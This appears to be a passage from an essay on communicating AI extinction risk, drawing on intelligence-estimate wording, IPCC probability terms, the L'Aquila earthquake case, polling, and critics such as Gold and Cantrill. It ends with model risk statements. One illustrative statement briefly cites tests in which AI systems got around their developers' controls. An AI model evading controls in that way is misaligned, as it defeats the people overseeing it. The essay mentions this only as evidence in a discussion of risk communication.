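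The complaint also comes from people whose main fear isn't extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October. He admitted that resigning from OpenAI with a warning had become a cliché. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and describes his worries as mostly about more everyday harms.

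Critics sometimes accuse the same AI company of exaggerating risk as marketing and of softening it. Both accusations could be right about different audiences. Anthropic told investors about an existential threat and told Congress about a misconfiguration. A company has reason to disclose dangers to investors, who can sue if they lose money over a danger it hid, and to avoid alarming legislators, who can pass a law.

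Amodei defends mild wording by arguing that alarming language has already backfired. In January he blamed "some of the least sensible voices" of 2023 and 2024 for sounding like religion or science fiction and for demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks they provoked a backlash that left governments less willing to act. This is a reasonable argument for a calm tone, but a company can be calm and still be exact, as the European Space Agency was in its announcement about asteroid 2024 YR4.

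## How people understand warnings about unlikely disasters

In March 1951 the CIA's estimates office warned the rest of the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the office's senior analysts, what odds he'd had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent. He wondered whether they had really agreed on any of the office's earlier estimates. No attack came in 1951, an outcome consistent with all the odds they gave.

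In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed a remedy, a chart he drew up with his colleague Max Foster that tied five phrases to numbers, from "almost certain" at about 93 percent down to "almost certainly not" at about 7 percent. They had started with eleven phrases but cut the list because their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. A note to readers defined "unlikely" as about one chance in four, so an estimate that Castro was unlikely to try shooting down an American spy plane left about a 25 percent chance that he would. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events that nobody could put odds on, and to use it without modifiers. He thought phrases like "distinctly possible" let a writer hint at odds without committing to any.

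Kent's chart never became official. He called his opponents "poets". Some of them argued that exact terms look silly when the evidence is thin. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss careful wording however hard the writer works at it. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about most other terms.

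### What readers hear in "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a chart like Kent's. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether it worked. They had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and mark on a slider the probability they thought the scientists meant. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the panel's numerical range beside each probability term, and a fourth saw a narrower range. The table below gives the median answers, combining the first two groups in one column and the last two in the other.

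| Term | What the panel means | Readers who saw words only in the text | Readers who saw numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, the typical reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean a one in three chance. Even when readers could click to see the official definitions, about half gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely above 10 percent. Answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term, though the wording of the sentences may have caused some of the confusion. The researchers had reworded four of them to balance the list, and one called it "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

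Printing the numbers in the text reduced the share of best guesses outside the panel's range from 53 to 41 percent. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that in a later study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, 27 percent read the terms as the panel intended, and 40 percent did when they also saw numbers. Fordham University reports that the numbers helped most with the most extreme terms, where they doubled the rate of correct readings. Numbers are therefore worth including, although most people misread the terms even with them.

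Anthropic's *Risk Report* calls it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment has gone unnoticed in its models. A typical reader might take that to mean one chance in three. This seems to conflict with Scott Alexander's complaint that people hear "probably not" as "no", but the experiments measured what number people give when asked, and people can name a fairly high number and still do nothing.

Wording also affects what people do. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun told some people that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of helping and others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. People took both phrases to mean roughly a 30 percent chance. But about nine in ten of those who read the first phrase recommended the treatment, compared with only about a third of those who read the second. "AI could go catastrophically wrong" and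 "AI will probably not go catastrophically wrong" may affect people differently in the same way, since the first leads them to think about how it might happen and the second about why it won't.

Wording can also reduce scientists' credibility. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) describes a University of Essex study of more than 4,000 UK residents, in which some of the UN climate panel's terms made people think that scientists were divided or that a prediction was implausible.

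### L'Aquila

In early 2009, small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a local amateur predicted a large earthquake. On 30 March Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, arranged for an expert panel, the Major Risks Commission, to meet there the next day. Blitz Quotidiano quotes an intercepted call in which he told a regional official that the meeting was meant to shut up "any imbecile" and calm people.

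According to Eos, the experts judged a major earthquake improbable but could not rule one out. In a television interview recorded before they met, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said that scientists saw no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy, and encouraged people to relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that the reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night (Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*). Some of the dead would normally have left their homes after a tremor.

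In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that they had negligently played down the risk of an earthquake, though many people believed that Italy was punishing the scientists for failing to predict one. In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). On 20 November 2015 Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

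The judges gave their written reasons in 2016. Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), in the legal commentary *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, explain that the court held De Bernardinis responsible for some of the deaths and injuries because he had told the public there was no danger, when the experts had only thought an earthquake improbable. The court considered the commission's own work substantially correct. It also backed away from an earlier ruling, about a 1998 landslide, that had expected officials to plan for the most destructive event they could imagine.

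Cartlidge (2015), in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, notes that about 99 in 100 such swarms of tremors lead to no major earthquake, though a swarm is still a warning sign. An honest message could have included that number. About 70,000 people lived in the city, so if a major earthquake would kill around 300 of them, a 1 percent chance of one gave each resident roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of dying. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk was worth about $430, or about $4 a night over a hundred nights, which is less than most people would want for sleeping in a car. But the risk is highest in the hours after a strong tremor, which is when cautious residents traditionally went outside. Evacuating the city for months would probably have been a mistake, but it was also a mistake to discourage residents from going outside after strong tremors, an easy precaution they already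 took.

### Fear and false alarms

Officials who reassure people often do so because they fear a panic. Sunstein, the critic of the strong precautionary principle, described a related problem he called "probability neglect," in which people frightened by an outcome react to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. In a 2001 experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful electric shock.

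| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The median payment to avoid losing money rose eighteenfold with the probability, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half. The payments were hypothetical, but if extinction frightens people at least as much as a shock does, someone who hears that the risk is 1 percent may respond much like someone who hears 50 percent. Those risks justify very different policies on delaying AI. This probability neglect is a reason to tie a warning to a particular action, so that people don't have to rely on their fear to decide how much to do.

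The other common worry is that people stop heeding warnings after false alarms, and the evidence on this is mixed. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of coastal South Carolina after two evacuation orders in 1996, for hurricanes that struck North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little effect on who left the second time. But a 2009 study of American tornado warnings by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths where the false alarm rate was higher. About three in four warnings in the period they studied were false alarms, and an increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

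In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether showing people probabilities could reduce the harm done by false alarms. Their volunteers decided each day whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a forecasting system. People followed the advice less when it produced more false alarms, though the effect was moderate. Those who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This makes sense, because someone told there is a 30 percent chance of ice has no reason to feel misled if the road stays dry. The European Space Agency took a similar approach with asteroid 2024 YR4, announcing from the start that it would almost certainly miss Earth.

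Forecasters issue tornado warnings hundreds of times a year, so people can learn how often the warnings are right. People have no such record for warnings of an AI catastrophe. If companies keep predicting disaster within a year or two and it doesn't come, people will probably discount the next warning.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content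 would differ.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This would support the critics, but the effect was borderline statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

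This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, but the participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away. The critics also worry about how newspapers, legislators and research funders divide their limited time and money, and an experiment on individual opinions can't show whether that has changed.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied what moves people to take part in public debate. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Their tests supported this, as messages about jobs, relationships and mental health engaged people more. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can believe a warning about extinction a little more after reading it and still care more about losing their job.

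### After the September warnings

Several organisations polled Americans in the weeks after Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic spoke publicly about extinction. In a Politico poll from 13 to 15 September, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of it and 26 percent a moderate one (The Blaze's *Poll* (2026)). If the first group meant it literally, one American adult in six is about as pessimistic as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. I doubt that many of them live as if they believed it. The poll's options are as vague as the phrases Kent complained about, because nobody knows what probability a respondent attaches to a "moderate" risk.

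Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 percent). Eighty-six percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development.

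It is less clear that the warnings changed anyone's mind. In the same poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August, but a change that small could easily be chance in a sample of 1,277 people (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Opinion has split along political lines since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent.

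Most people seem settled on wanting AI slowed down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few want it stopped completely, mostly because people hope for medical advances and fear falling behind China. Slowing AI without stopping it resembles the policy that Amodei calls pacing, though only 24 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had even some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

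### The case against quoting a number

Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would assume that the number came from engineers' calculations. Jake Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people, including journalists, similarly hear "10 percent" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and think it is an expert measurement. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he objects that there are no past cases to count, whereas epidemiologists could compare Covid with earlier outbreaks. He adds that Hubinger finished college only in 2019. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should explain them, but writes that "warning people does not require a made-up probability."

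Gold is right about how people hear the number. His point about inexperience is weaker, since Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on AI for half a century, gives a similar estimate. His remedy also brings back the problem Kent discovered, because "serious risks" is very close to "serious possibility", which a group of experts took to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. It would be better for Hubinger to give the number and say plainly that it is a personal judgment.

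In *The contagion of fear*, Bryan Cantrill (2026) objects on moral grounds to experts spreading fear. When he was a first-year student, he and some friends ran into a crowded computer lab and shouted that a virus was spreading. People pulled out cables and lost their term papers, and some refused to believe it was a prank even when the students confessed. Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, concluded that the public has to trust experts and that experts must not abuse that trust by frightening people. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger have done so. He also observes that when many experts are frightened, their number starts to look like evidence, even if most of them are frightened because the others are.

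That last point is strong, because ten researchers who have all read the same essays and work in the same few buildings don't provide ten independent estimates. But the comparison with the prank fails, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger evidently believes what he said. An expert who thinks there is a one in ten chance of extinction and keeps quiet also abuses the public's trust. Cantrill's own reassurance has the same gap as the warnings he dislikes. He argues that an AI needs people or machines to act in the physical world, and that robots probably won't be capable enough within the decade. This is a reason for a lower estimate of the risk, but he doesn't give an estimate.

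Some critics would prefer less public discussion of extinction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial called such talk fearmongering and not constructive. *Big bang, low bar* disagrees, arguing that a serious discussion should require less evidence when the possible harm is enormous. Silence also affects people. The residents of L'Aquila would have been better off hearing "improbable, but we can't rule it out" than a reassuring interview.

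### What a sound statement contains

Each of these problems has a fairly simple remedy, and a statement about AI risk needs six things to apply them all.

- **The event.** Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event precisely before giving its probability, because readers who disagree about what counts as "large" or "abrupt" will disagree about the probability too. "Catastrophe" has the same defect unless the speaker gives a death toll.
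- **The period.** A risk over ten years sounds absurdly high to someone who thinks it applies to this year's models.
- **A number with a range.** Budescu and colleagues recommend giving both words and numbers, with a wider range where the evidence is weaker. Their readers gave narrower answers when they saw narrower ranges, so people do notice the width.
- **Whether the number assumes further safety work.** Without this, nobody can tell a reassuring forecast from a reason to stop spending.
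- **The basis.** "My own judgment" is an acceptable answer, and it meets Gold's objection.
- **The action proposed.** This gives frightened people something in proportion to do, and lets everyone else check whether the number supports it.

The event, period and number should be in the same sentence, since headline writers cut whatever is in the next one. Here is a statement of the alarming kind: "AI could kill us all." Rewritten, with numbers that are only illustrative, it might read:

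> I think there is about a 10 percent chance, or 1 in 10, that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036, though I could defend anything from 2 to 30 percent. This assumes that companies keep their present safeguards and add nothing more. The estimate is my own judgment, not a calculation, based on tests in which AI systems got around our controls and on the lack of any proven way to control systems far more capable than people. I think a year's delay for all developers would cut the risk by about three-tenths, and I want governments to require one.

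And here is a dismissive one: "AI doom is science fiction." The rewritten version uses Cantrill's argument about the physical world, though the numbers are again invented:

> I think there is a very small chance, about 1 in 5,000, that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036, though I could defend anything from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500. This is my own judgment, and it assumes no safeguards beyond the present ones. An AI would need factories, laboratories and people to kill everyone, and I don't expect it to control enough of them in ten years. I oppose a compulsory delay, but I would let outside evaluators into the companies.

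The rewritten statements are less exciting, but a reader can test them. By the earlier estimates of what a year's delay for everyone would sacrifice, the delay is justified if it removes at least 0.21 percentage points of extinction risk when AI's benefits are moderate, or 1.8 points when they are very large. The first speaker expects it to remove three points, which is enough in both cases. At the bottom of that speaker's range it would remove only 0.6 points, which is enough only if the benefits are moderate. The second speaker's highest estimate of the total risk is 0.2 points, so that speaker is right to oppose the delay in both cases.

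Fifty outside evaluators, by contrast, would be worth the money if they removed about 1/14,000 of the risk that the second speaker estimates. Although the two speakers' estimates differ by a factor of 500, both should still want the evaluators. Nobody could have found this agreement from the claims "AI could kill us all" and "AI doom is science fiction", which give no probabilities.
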